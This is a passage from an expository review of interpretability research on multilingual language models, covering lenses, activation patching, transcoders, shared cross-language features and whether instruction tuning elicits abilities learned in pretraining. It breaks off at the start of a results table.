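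The logit lens cannot represent the concept of a flower independently of language, because it has to divide its probability among tokens, and most tokens belong to particular languages. Suppose that a middle-layer vector holds only the concept, and that its score is 6 for "flower" and 4 for 花. With these invented scores, the formula makes "flower" more than seven times as probable, because exp(6) / exp(4) is about 7.4. A small lean towards English in the vector can therefore appear as a clear choice of an English word.

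Whether the middle layers appear to favour English depends on how their vectors are read. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared the logit lens with two other methods. The tuned lens first applies a transformation trained to predict the final layer's vector from a middle layer's. The other method ignores tokens and estimates which language's typical activations a vector most resembles. On questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave the most weight to English, while the other two methods favoured the language of the question.

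Each method has a weakness that could produce its result. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it may erase an intermediate English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The method based on typical activations may pick up traces of a script or its tokenization. The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent tokens the same way the last layer does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that this assumption fails for some models, such as BLOOM, where the logit lens does not give plausible predictions. Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot tell which reading, if any, best reflects the model's computation.

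In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) decoded the same middle-layer vector into both English and Chinese. They used the Jacobian lens, which is fitted on a collection of text and transforms a middle-layer vector before decoding it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the lens, had cited English tokens decoded from a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model was working in English. He and colleagues fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then asked the model Qwen3.5-9B, in Chinese, for the capital of the UK. At layer 26, the lens fitted on English gave "London" and the lens fitted on Chinese gave 伦敦, the Chinese for London.

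The English and Chinese lenses also disagreed on another model, Ministral-3-8B, where their top tokens differed on 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on at most 10%. He and colleagues also broke down each lens's score for its top token into components that many tokens share. In the London example, the same component contributed most to both words, as one would expect if the vector holds the city and the lens determines the language. The ordinary logit lens needs no fitting, so the result does not directly undermine the earlier studies, but it shows that English tokens alone are poor evidence that a model computes in English.

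Comparing the vectors with one another, without decoding them, does not show whether the middle layers work in English or in a shared code either. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that activations for high-resource languages resembled the English ones more closely than activations for other languages did, and interprets this as convergence on an English-centred pathway. But French and English activations would also be similar if both had moved towards a common form that was no more English than French.

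### Moving concepts and languages between prompts

A lens shows what researchers can decode from a vector, but the later layers may use something different. Activation patching tests what those layers use. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves layer j's output vector at one token. Then the researcher runs the model on a target prompt, replaces layer j's output vector at a chosen token with the saved one, and continues the run through the remaining layers. If the output changes, the saved vector contained something that those layers use.

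Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied this to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. For example, the source prompt might be to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They first copied the vector at the last token from the source prompt to the target prompt, one layer at a time. Copying it at layers 0 to 11 did not change the answer, the Chinese word for lemon. At layers 12 to 16, the model tended to answer "limone", Italian for lemon, so the patch had changed the language but not the concept. In later layers, the answer became "libro", Italian for book. At this position, the model therefore determines the output language a few layers before the concept.

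To change only the concept, the researchers patched the prompt at the word to be translated instead of at the end, replacing the vectors in a chosen layer and all later ones. The model then gave the Chinese word for book if the replacement started at layer 15 or earlier.

This could still happen if the model stored "book, in German" as an inseparable unit and had a dedicated route for translating German into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues designed a test to rule this out. If the vector for a word in language i is a sum c + l_i, where c is the concept and l_i is the language, then the average over several languages still contains c, plus the average of the l_i. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be unusable by any translation route. They averaged vectors from five prompts whose source words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the result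 into the French-to-Chinese prompt. This raised the probability of the right Chinese word, while averaging over prompts with a single language pair brought no such gain. Five other models also did better with the multilingual average.

For simple nouns, this is good evidence against a separate translation route for each pair of languages, but it doesn't rule out that the model translates through English. If Llama 2 turned the word for "book" in every language into the same English-like representation, the five vectors would be nearly identical, and their average would work just as well.

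Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, came closer to separating the two accounts. They studied EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, with English making up half of its data for most of pretraining. They compared patching in an average over dozens of language pairs that did not include English with patching in a vector from a prompt that only asked the model to repeat an English word. When the output was in English, the English patch worked best early in training. When the output was in Chinese or Russian, it did no better than the non-English average, and sometimes worse. If the middle layers worked in English, the English patch should have been hard to beat. The comparison somewhat favors the average, though, because averaging many vectors reduces noise and the English patch came from a single kind of prompt.

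They also tested 26 versions of the model saved during pretraining. The English and non-English patches behaved similarly from early on, so there was little sign that the model first built an English concept space and later attached other languages to it.

Their manual check of the answers shows that some of the apparent gain from averaging comes from choosing between meanings rather than translating better. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch, EuroLLM sometimes chose the avocado. When patched with the average, it chose "attorney", the answer the test expected, because the words in the other languages share only that sense. The same may be true of some of the gain that Dumas and colleagues measured.

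### English as the default output language

English does have a special position in a more recent patching experiment, but not the one the pivot account gives it. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) picked texts that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the last-token vector from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied in a vector from a good run on an unrelated text.

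In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying a vector from a translation into English switched most outputs to English from around layer 16. A vector from an unrelated text worked equally well, so at that depth the vector evidently made later layers write in English but contained nothing usable about the text itself. The content became available one layer later. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying the vector for the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Vectors from unrelated questions gave accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. In Qwen3.5-9B and, less sharply, in Llama-3.1-8B, the output language also switched before the content became available.

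Qian and Scherrer call the signal an English default, but the good runs had been asked to translate into English, so the vector may have carried that request. Their better evidence is that switches to other target languages mostly came at layers 22 to 24 and succeeded less often than switches to English. Switching worked on at most 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, and on 12% between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. Dumas and colleagues had found that Italian was fixed as the output language before the concept was, so the order may vary with the model or the language. A failed patch is also weak evidence because Qian and Scherrer changed one token position in one layer at a time, and the relevant information may be elsewhere.

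An English signal without content is hard to reconcile with a literal pivot, where the English representation would have to carry the meaning. It fits better with a model that handles meaning in a form shared across languages, chooses the output language partly separately, and tends towards English. This tendency might also help explain why models overfitted to a small English dataset switched to English when answering requests in other languages, although nobody has tested this link.

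The experiments suggest that models use a shared space that leans towards English, some more than others. In translation tests without English, Bayazit and colleagues found that the logit lens gave English words a relatively high probability in Llama 2, a lower one in the more multilingual Aya-23, and the lowest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. English often has a privileged position, as the pivot account holds, but there is little evidence that models work in English sentences.

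### What each account predicts for tuning in another language

Dumas and colleagues suggest that shared representations would explain why instruction tuning in English carries over to other languages. Their experiments concern nouns, but a request also contains an instruction, such as "summarise this". The explanation requires that the instruction have a shared representation, as "book" does, and that tuning in English change how the model responds to it. If both hold, an English-like representation would explain the transfer as well as a neutral one, so the success of English tuning doesn't show which the model uses.

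Tuning a model entirely in Italian would be more informative. On the pivot account, the model first converts Italian examples into an English-like form, and mistakes in the conversion weaken the training. English should therefore work better for tuning, and a model tuned in Italian should follow English requests at least as well as Italian ones. On the shared-space account, tuning in Italian should work nearly as well as tuning in English if the model knows both languages well, and any advantage for English should shrink as the pretraining data becomes more balanced.

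The finding that English is often not the best training language fits the shared-space account better than the English-pivot account. It does not rule out a weaker version of the pivot account, because a model may convert Italian into an English-based form so well that the loss in performance is too small to measure. Poor results in low-resource languages don't help decide between the two accounts, since a model trained on little Swahili will convert it badly into any internal form. A cleaner test would use a model pretrained without English. If its middle layers still represented different languages in similar ways, the sharing could not depend on English.

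Bayazit and colleagues expected tuning in English to make the middle layers more English, but they found only small differences between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, much smaller than the changes during pretraining. Training a model to reason in another language may have a larger effect. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of a model's written reasoning. Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than CAT-Thinking, a model that reasons in Japanese. In CAT-Thinking, Japanese tokens seemed to have a high probability from the early layers on. The researchers took this as a sign that the Japanese reasoning was more than a translation added at the end, but cautioned that the logit lens provides suggestive rather than causal evidence.

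## Features and circuits that serve several languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small language model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its middle layers used many of the same internal parts for all four languages, so languages can share these parts without English in the training data.

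To find this out, the researchers had to divide the model's activity into parts with a recognisable meaning. Related tools can also trace how one part affects another. The patching experiments on words such as "book" showed that a vector contains a concept, but they could not trace how the model gets from the concept to an answer. A circuit is a set of model parts and connections that together carry out a task. English tuning can change how a model acts on German requests only if the two languages share at least parts of their circuits as well as their concepts.

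### Dividing activations into features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features rather than single neurons. A feature is a direction in the activations that represents something recognisable, such as a concept or a language.

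A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds features. It takes in a vector x of a language model's activations, computes a much longer list of numbers f, and rebuilds the original vector from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts both matrices W and both vectors b to minimise

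‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

over a large collection of activations. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. The language model itself stays unchanged.

After training the autoencoder, researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If a feature responds to "small", "petit" and 小, they might call it "small size" and conclude that it serves three languages.

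### Tracing how features affect one another

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder instead takes in what goes into an MLP and learns to reproduce what comes out, again using only a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to trace circuits with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

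a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k.

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The matrix E_ℓ determines what activates the features at layer ℓ, and D_{k→ℓ} determines what the features from layer k add to the output at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real MLP output y_ℓ, summed over layers, plus the penalty

λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖ a_{ℓ,i}),

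where d_{ℓ,i} is all the output vectors of feature i at layer ℓ joined into one, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features.

The researchers then build an attribution graph, a map of how the features produced one particular output. They replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder and add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder misses on that prompt. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at the values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

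A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_{s→t} adds up all the direct routes from its output vectors to the input vector of t. If a "small" feature has activation 3 and a weight of 0.4 towards a "large" feature, for example, it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Researchers then manually group features with related meanings.

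The graph describes the model with the transcoder inserted, which may compute the same output differently from the original model. Researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features' activity in the original model. The graph also shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since re-implemented the method, making it available for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

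### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The transcoder had 30 million features. In one test, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, ending each prompt with an opening quotation mark so that the next word would be the answer.

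The three graphs were similar but not identical. Features for small size were active at the word "small", and features for opposites were active at the end of the prompt. Together they activated features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language of the prompt, partly from the quotation mark, and activated others that promote words in that language. The two routes combined to produce the right word in the right language. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten mattered enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

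The researchers tested the graphs by swapping one ingredient at a time in the original model:

- **The operation.** They suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **The word.** They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again taken from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt.
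- **The language.** They replaced the early features that track the language of the prompt with those of another language. The model answered the same question in the new language.

The operation swap is the closest to instruction following, because "give the opposite" is a short instruction. The researchers changed the operation using features from an English prompt, and the model carried out the new operation on French and Chinese words too. Tuning changes weights rather than temporary activity, but if it changed how the model responds to such features, the effect should also reach all three languages.

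To make the swap, the researchers added the synonym features at six times their normal activation, which could push the model into states that do not occur in ordinary use. But the answer changed at about four times the normal activation in all three languages, as one would expect if the languages share a circuit.

The graphs also don't explain how the features for opposites help the model get from "small" to "large", which is a central step. These features seem to work by changing where attention heads attend. The method holds attention fixed, so the graphs show only that the features help.

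English was also the default output language. The features for largeness promoted English words more directly than French or Chinese words, which relied more on features specific to the output language. This agrees with the patching experiments in which models switched to English output before any content was available.

### How much of a text's features its translation shares

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether sharing extends beyond such prompts by giving the model paragraphs on many topics, along with French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they recorded every feature active anywhere in the paragraph, then divided the number active in both languages by the number active in either. If an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 100 features and have 50 in common, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or a third. They used pairs of unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

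Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. Comparing two models cannot establish that size caused the increase, since they may differ in other ways, such as their training data.

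The result shows that the finished Claude model has the parts needed to learn something in one language and apply it in another. Anthropic took it to suggest that Claude can do this, but the experiment did not involve any learning.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a preliminary follow-up, reports that overlap increased with the length of the text. Longer texts give stray features more chances to become active in both languages, so the researchers also compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with the matching French sentences. The last sentences tended to overlap more, even though they were no longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences tended to overlap less than the first. Both results suggest that the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text, and that the languages share this representation. If so, prompts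 of a few words may understate how much two languages share in longer requests.

### Training with less English, and with none

Claude's training data is not public, so researchers cannot relate the sharing to the mix of languages in it. Harrasse and colleagues controlled the mix by pretraining their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other four languages had equal shares of the rest. At 90% English, each of the others had 2.5%, or about 89 million tokens.

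For each mixture, the researchers trained a 12-layer model with about 178 million weights on web text, and a 4-layer model with about 69 million weights on simple children's stories. They trained a ninth model, also with 12 layers, on equal amounts of text in the four languages other than English. All the models used the same tokenizer, built from equal amounts of text in all five languages. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on activations drawn equally from the languages, because otherwise the features might have been skewed towards the language with the most text.

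They measured how multilingual each feature is with entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. They took the 100 text sequences that activated the feature most strongly and counted how many were in each language. If p_l is the share in language l, the score is

H = −Σ_l p_l log p_l,

divided by log 5 so that it runs from 0 to 1. A feature whose sequences are all in one language scores 0, and one with 20 sequences in each of the five languages scores 1.

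Suppose 40 of a feature's top 100 sequences are in English, 30 in French, 20 in German, 10 in Arabic and none in Chinese. With natural logarithms, the four terms are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 1.28. Dividing by log 5 (1.61) gives a score of 0.80. If 96 sequences were in French and one in each of the other languages, the score would be 0.14. When averaging over a layer, the researchers gave more weight to features that are active more often.

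In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The pattern appeared with every share of English, and the model without English had a very similar curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, showed the same rise and fall except for a jump in the last layer, which may come from how its transcoder was trained. In the four-layer models, all layers had similar scores, so the pattern may require a deeper model.

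Harrasse and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that the shared space does not depend on English, but not their broader conclusion that it is a property of the architecture. The architecture alone does not seem to explain it, because *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* reports that in BLOOM, another multilingual model, languages came to share more of their grammar circuits as pretraining went on. The score in the early layers is low partly because many features there respond to a single token, and most tokens belong mainly to one language or script.

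The score shows which languages activate a feature, but not what the model uses it for. For the models that had learned English, the researchers also drew attribution graphs. When the next word carried meaning, as in "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the graphs contained groups of multilingual features in the middle layers, even in the model whose training data was 90% English. When the next word was a preposition, as after the French "J'ai bu une tasse" (I drank a cup), most of the circuit consisted of features specific to one language. Using the logit lens, Schut and colleagues had seen a similar difference between content words and function words.

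### How the model selects the output language

If the middle layers are largely shared, something has to determine the language of the answer. Harrasse and colleagues found a small number of features in the late layers that are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. These features receive input from earlier features and from the tokens. They tend to be inactive at the start of a text, where the first few tokens may not show whether it is in French, English or German.

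The researchers switched off these features for one language and added those of another, using activations from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language moved much higher in the model's ranking of next words. To make it the top prediction, they usually had to change further features or search for a suitable intervention strength. The late features help control the output language but do not determine it alone. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the successful language swap acted on features in the first few layers, which suggests that a model carries information about the language along a chain from input to output.

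English had fewer of these very active features than the other languages. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer for English because English is the default. Separate features for the task and the language would help explain why instruction tuning can teach a model what to do but leave it prone to answering in the wrong language.

They also report that between 77% and 84% of the features specific to another language are specific to English too, and that this figure rises with English's share of the training data. This result is harder to interpret, because they define a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if its sequences were split exactly in half between them. The figures must measure something else, so they are weak evidence that other languages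 converge on English as its share grows.

### Why shared features do not prevent failures

Even the models trained on equal amounts of all five languages did better in English. Harrasse and colleagues looked for the cause with simple prompts, such as one asking for the opposite of "men". In the graphs, one route ran through features for men and women and promoted "women", while a competing route copied "men" from the prompt. When the model failed, the first route was missing or weak.

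In the model trained on 90% English, the features for men and women did not appear in the Arabic graph. They appeared once the share of English fell to 50%. A model's middle layers can therefore be multilingual on average and still lack a particular connection in one language.

The researchers strengthened the route to the right answer and weakened the copying route, trying a range of strengths for each. This corrected every failed example. The result is weak evidence that the right features were present but not active enough, because amplifying features that promote "women" should eventually produce that word, whatever caused the original mistake.

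Tokenization was part of the problem. The shared tokenizer gave each language a fair share of the vocabulary, but it split Arabic into 1.97 tokens per word, compared with 1.53 for English. The researchers classed 89% of the Arabic tokens as fragments without meaning, compared with 58% of the English ones. For example, the tokenizer split "reading" into "read" and "ing", but it split the Arabic for "the radar" into three tokens that did not match the word's parts. In Arabic, the model used its first few layers largely to put words back together, and the connections from the tokens to the features needed for the task were weaker.

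The researchers then used model diffing, which compares a model before and after further training to find what changed inside it. They trained copies of a model on more text in German, Arabic or Chinese. They then continued training the transcoder on each copy's activations and compared each feature's direction before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

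The largest changes were in the late layers, where the features that changed most generally raised the probability of words in the language of the extra text. Some early features became better at assembling words in German and Arabic, but Chinese words became more fragmented. Retraining the transcoder may have caused some of the changes, but the overall pattern suggests that the models improved mainly by getting better at producing output in the language.

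This result shows that training a model with shared features doesn't necessarily change those features, which any account of transfer has to consider. If instruction tuning in English also changed mostly the late features for English, it would do little for German. However, the extra training here was ordinary text prediction, which rewards a model for producing typical words of the language. Instruction tuning rewards it for carrying out a request, so the result doesn't show where instruction tuning acts.

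### Grammar in English and Chinese

Grammar allows a more controlled test of sharing, because linguists know which operations two languages have in common. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares a task that works the same way in English and Chinese with one that does not.

In the first task, each text introduced two people, such as Susan and Mary, then mentioned Susan again as she handed over a drink. The model had to name the recipient, Mary. Earlier research had found a circuit for this task in GPT-2. Some attention heads detect that one name occurs twice, others keep the model from attending to that name, and a third group copies the other name to the output.

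Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same circuit for English and Chinese in a small version of BLOOM. They recorded how often each attention head made an important contribution to a task. The correlation across heads was 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of the task, compared with 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task. Some of the overlap between the languages therefore comes from heads that are useful for many tasks, but those heads don't account for all of it.

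The researchers then looked at two models trained separately, GPT-2 on English and CPM on Chinese, and found that both had developed similar circuits. Two languages can therefore have similar circuits without any transfer between them, because the task has a natural solution. Transfer requires a model to use the same weights for both languages, as BLOOM did with many of its attention heads.

The second task was to complete sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which requires "walked" in English but the unchanged verb in Chinese. In a small Qwen model, one group of heads copied the verb in both languages. Two other heads promoted past-tense forms and mattered mainly in English.

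Switching off the last few MLPs had a similarly selective effect. The share of English examples in which the model ranked the past form above the present fell from 97% to 47%, about chance. In Chinese, the share of examples in which the right verb was the top prediction fell only from 25% to 24%. The low starting point makes the Chinese result less informative, but the model seems to have added English-only parts to a largely shared circuit.

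### Subject-verb agreement in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* examines more languages, using six models from five families. The models had to choose the verb form that goes with a pronoun. In Spanish, for instance, one prompt might give the verb "hablar" (to speak) followed by "él" (he), which requires "habla", while a matching prompt gives "yo" (I) instead, which requires "hablo". The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from the first prompt into the second, a method called activation patching, and measured how far this moved the model towards "habla".

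Let Δ be the model's score for "habla" minus its score for "hablo". The recovery due to a head is

(Δ_patched − Δ_second) / (Δ_first − Δ_second).

If Δ is 4 on the first prompt, −2 on the second and −0.5 after the replacement, the head restores 1.5 of the 6 points of difference, a recovery of 0.25. Repeating this for every head shows which heads matter for agreement in each language.

Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the correlation between two such maps averaged 0.59 but varied considerably between pairs. A broader measure also covers languages without such verb changes, and their maps were much less similar to the rest. These languages included Swedish, a relative of German, as well as Chinese, so the sharing seems to depend on whether a language needs the operation. The results for English support this reading. In all six models, the English map resembled those of the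 other languages more closely for forms such as "speaks", the only present-tense form that takes an ending, than for forms without one.

The shared heads also attended to similar parts of the prompt in different languages, with an average similarity of about 0.93. This score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers described each head's attention with just three numbers: the shares that went to the pronoun, the basic form of the verb and everything else. They also left out prompts that the model got wrong, so the maps cover only successful agreement and cannot show why a model fails in a language.

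### Using a direction from one language in another

Two languages could use the same attention head to carry different signals. To test for this, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues looked for a single direction in the residual stream that controls a grammatical choice (*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, 2026).

To find the direction for number, for example, they took sentence openings such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". Let b be the model's vector at some point in the first and s its vector at the same point in the second. They replaced b with

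b + ((s − b) · a) a,

where a is a direction of length 1. This gives b the same position along a as s, and leaves everything else in the vector unchanged. Training adjusted a until the replacement made the model predict "are" instead of "is". The researchers then applied the direction learned in English to Italian or Bulgarian sentences without adjusting it.

They did this in 15 languages with four models of up to 3.4 billion weights, although they could not run every test in every language. Besides number, they studied whether a pronoun is "he" or "she", and sentences such as "I know what she saw", where "what" takes the place of the object after "saw". Directions learned in one language worked significantly better in other languages than in two controls, which tested each direction on an unrelated grammatical choice and on a meaningless choice between words such as "dog" and "run". Directions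 for number and for the "what" sentences also carried over when the researchers changed the words the model had to choose between, so these directions were not tied to particular translations.

For all three constructions, the directions worked better between languages with similar grammar, and grammatical distance predicted this better than language family did. For one model, the researchers also had counts of the training documents in each language. They concluded that the amount of text had little influence. The results for number and the "what" sentences fit that conclusion, but for pronouns the correlations between the amount of text and transfer were 0.63 and 0.77. Each calculation included only 7 to 13 languages, too few to settle whether the amount of text matters.

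Shaham and colleagues, by contrast, had found that similarity between languages did not predict well how instruction tuning transfers. The two findings are compatible if whether a model shares a grammatical operation between two languages depends on whether both use it in a similar way. Summarizing a text on request, however, is the same task whether or not a language's verbs agree with their subjects.

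### From a single word to a request

Most of these tasks end in one predicted word, and researchers usually choose them because one answer is clearly right. They test grammar, vocabulary and simple relations such as opposites. Following an open-ended instruction is more complex. To write the story about the frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT had to treat a French sentence as a request, work out what to write and keep to the request over many sentences. None of these studies traces a circuit for that. Features for opposites show that a model can represent a small operation in the same way across several languages, but they don't show that it also has a shared representation for recognizing a request and carrying it out.

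Only the agreement study compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. It covered 16 languages and one pair of models from each of five families, and found that the sharing stayed largely the same, with small changes in no consistent direction. During BLOOM's pretraining, by contrast, the similarity tended to rise over eight versions saved between steps 1,000 and 300,000. The sharing therefore seems to form in pretraining and survive instruction tuning.

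This comparison doesn't show that tuning left the heads unchanged. The researchers compared languages within each model, but didn't directly compare a base model's maps with those of its tuned version. If tuning had changed a shared head in the same way for Spanish and Russian, the two maps could have remained as similar as before. Transfer would require this kind of change in the parts of the model that handle requests.

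## Whether tuning teaches instruction following or brings out what is already there

The study of subject-verb agreement found that languages shared their grammar circuits about as much after instruction tuning as before it. One possible explanation is the elicitation account, the view that instruction tuning teaches little and mainly brings out behaviour learned in pretraining. On this view, if GPT-3 could already answer requests in French, English tuning only had to make it do so more often. OpenAI offered an early version of this account when it suggested that tuning "unlocks" existing abilities.

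To explain cross-lingual transfer, the account makes three claims. A base model can already respond to requests in many languages, although it often continues the text in some other way. Tuning makes a response more likely. Little of what tuning changes is specific to the language of the tuning examples. If all three claims are true, tuning in English will also make responses in German more likely. The third claim matters most for transfer, but most of the experiments behind the account used only English.

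### Tuning on 1,000 examples

The best-known form of the account is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, proposed by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, which here means training the model to act as an assistant, then teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, the researchers tuned a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on the 1,000 examples of the LIMA dataset, without reinforcement learning.

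Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of the prompts, and equal to or better than the answer from DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, on 65%. The model could hold a conversation of several turns even though its tuning data contained none, and adding 30 example conversations greatly improved this ability.

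Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so the model could probably do so already. But the experiment doesn't show what the model learned from the examples. A thousand careful answers could still have taught it something about how an answer should relate to a request.

### Responses without requests

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the requests from the LIMA data and trained only on the responses. Ordinary instruction tuning minimises the average of

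−log p(response | instruction)

over the examples. Their method, response tuning, replaces the instruction with an empty string. The model learns what good responses look like, but gets no information about which request each one answers.

A language model then compared the answers with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The response-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion weights) won 43.3% of the comparisons, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo, an open model, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. OLMo is more informative because its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining. Many developers now do include it. A little under 10% of the LIMA responses begin by restating the request, but removing most of these openings hardly changed the result.

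Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model already gives the right response a higher probability than a wrong one, but gives other kinds of text a higher probability than either. Suppose that after the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", the model gives a probability of 0.01 to another recipe request, 0.001 to the recipe itself, and 0.00001 to an essay on US state names (the numbers are invented). If tuning makes every kind of response 100 times as likely relative to other text, the recipe becomes the most likely of the three, although the model has learned nothing about tiramisu or about matching responses to requests.

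One test of this idea measured how often a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than the response to a different, randomly chosen instruction. The base Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The measure is crude because long responses tend to get low probabilities whatever they contain, but the results show no sign that tuning improved the matching.

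Even tuning on a narrow range of responses can lead a model to follow general instructions. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama 2 on a single kind of task at a time and tested it on general requests. The win rate was 23.7% after tuning on mathematical word problems, 22.9% after poems, 16.9% after short Python programs and 14.6% after recipes. The model tuned on word problems usually gave an ordinary answer to an unrelated question, but often ended it with the four hash signs and a number that close every solution in its training data. The exception was a model tuned on chess games, which replied to almost everything with a chess game and won only 2.1% of comparisons.

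The researchers also got a base model to follow instructions without any training, by adjusting its word probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the response, penalise words that have already appeared, and change the probabilities of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts. If w is a possible next word and x is the text so far, the combined model uses

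p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This model won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned Llama 2. Without the list of 15 words, it won 16.3%. The list includes English words such as "I" and "should", so that rule would do less for answers in German. The rules about endings and repetition could work in any language, but Hewitt and colleagues tested them only in English.

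Later experiments suggest a larger role for the instructions. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, replaced shortened LIMA instructions with strings that look like noise to people but that language models can translate back. One such string mixes the words of a sentence about a share price with scraps of code and German. Three models tuned on the garbled instructions won between 47% and 52% of comparisons with the same models tuned on readable ones.

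Models tuned with random or empty instructions did clearly worse. On a collection of question-answering tests, the largest model scored 76.0% after tuning on readable instructions, 74.8% after garbled ones and 63.1% after empty ones. Pairing instructions with responses therefore teaches a model something useful, even when the instructions are not grammatical English. But the garbled instructions kept many of the original English words, so the experiment doesn't show that the language of the instructions is irrelevant.

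### What base models can do in other languages

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, examined the account's starting point in languages other than English. They gave base models a request and a space for the answer, either alone or after a short system instruction and three examples of good responses in the same language. The examples don't change the model's weights, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already has. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy.

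| Test language | Base model, request only | Base model, three examples | Instruction-tuned model |
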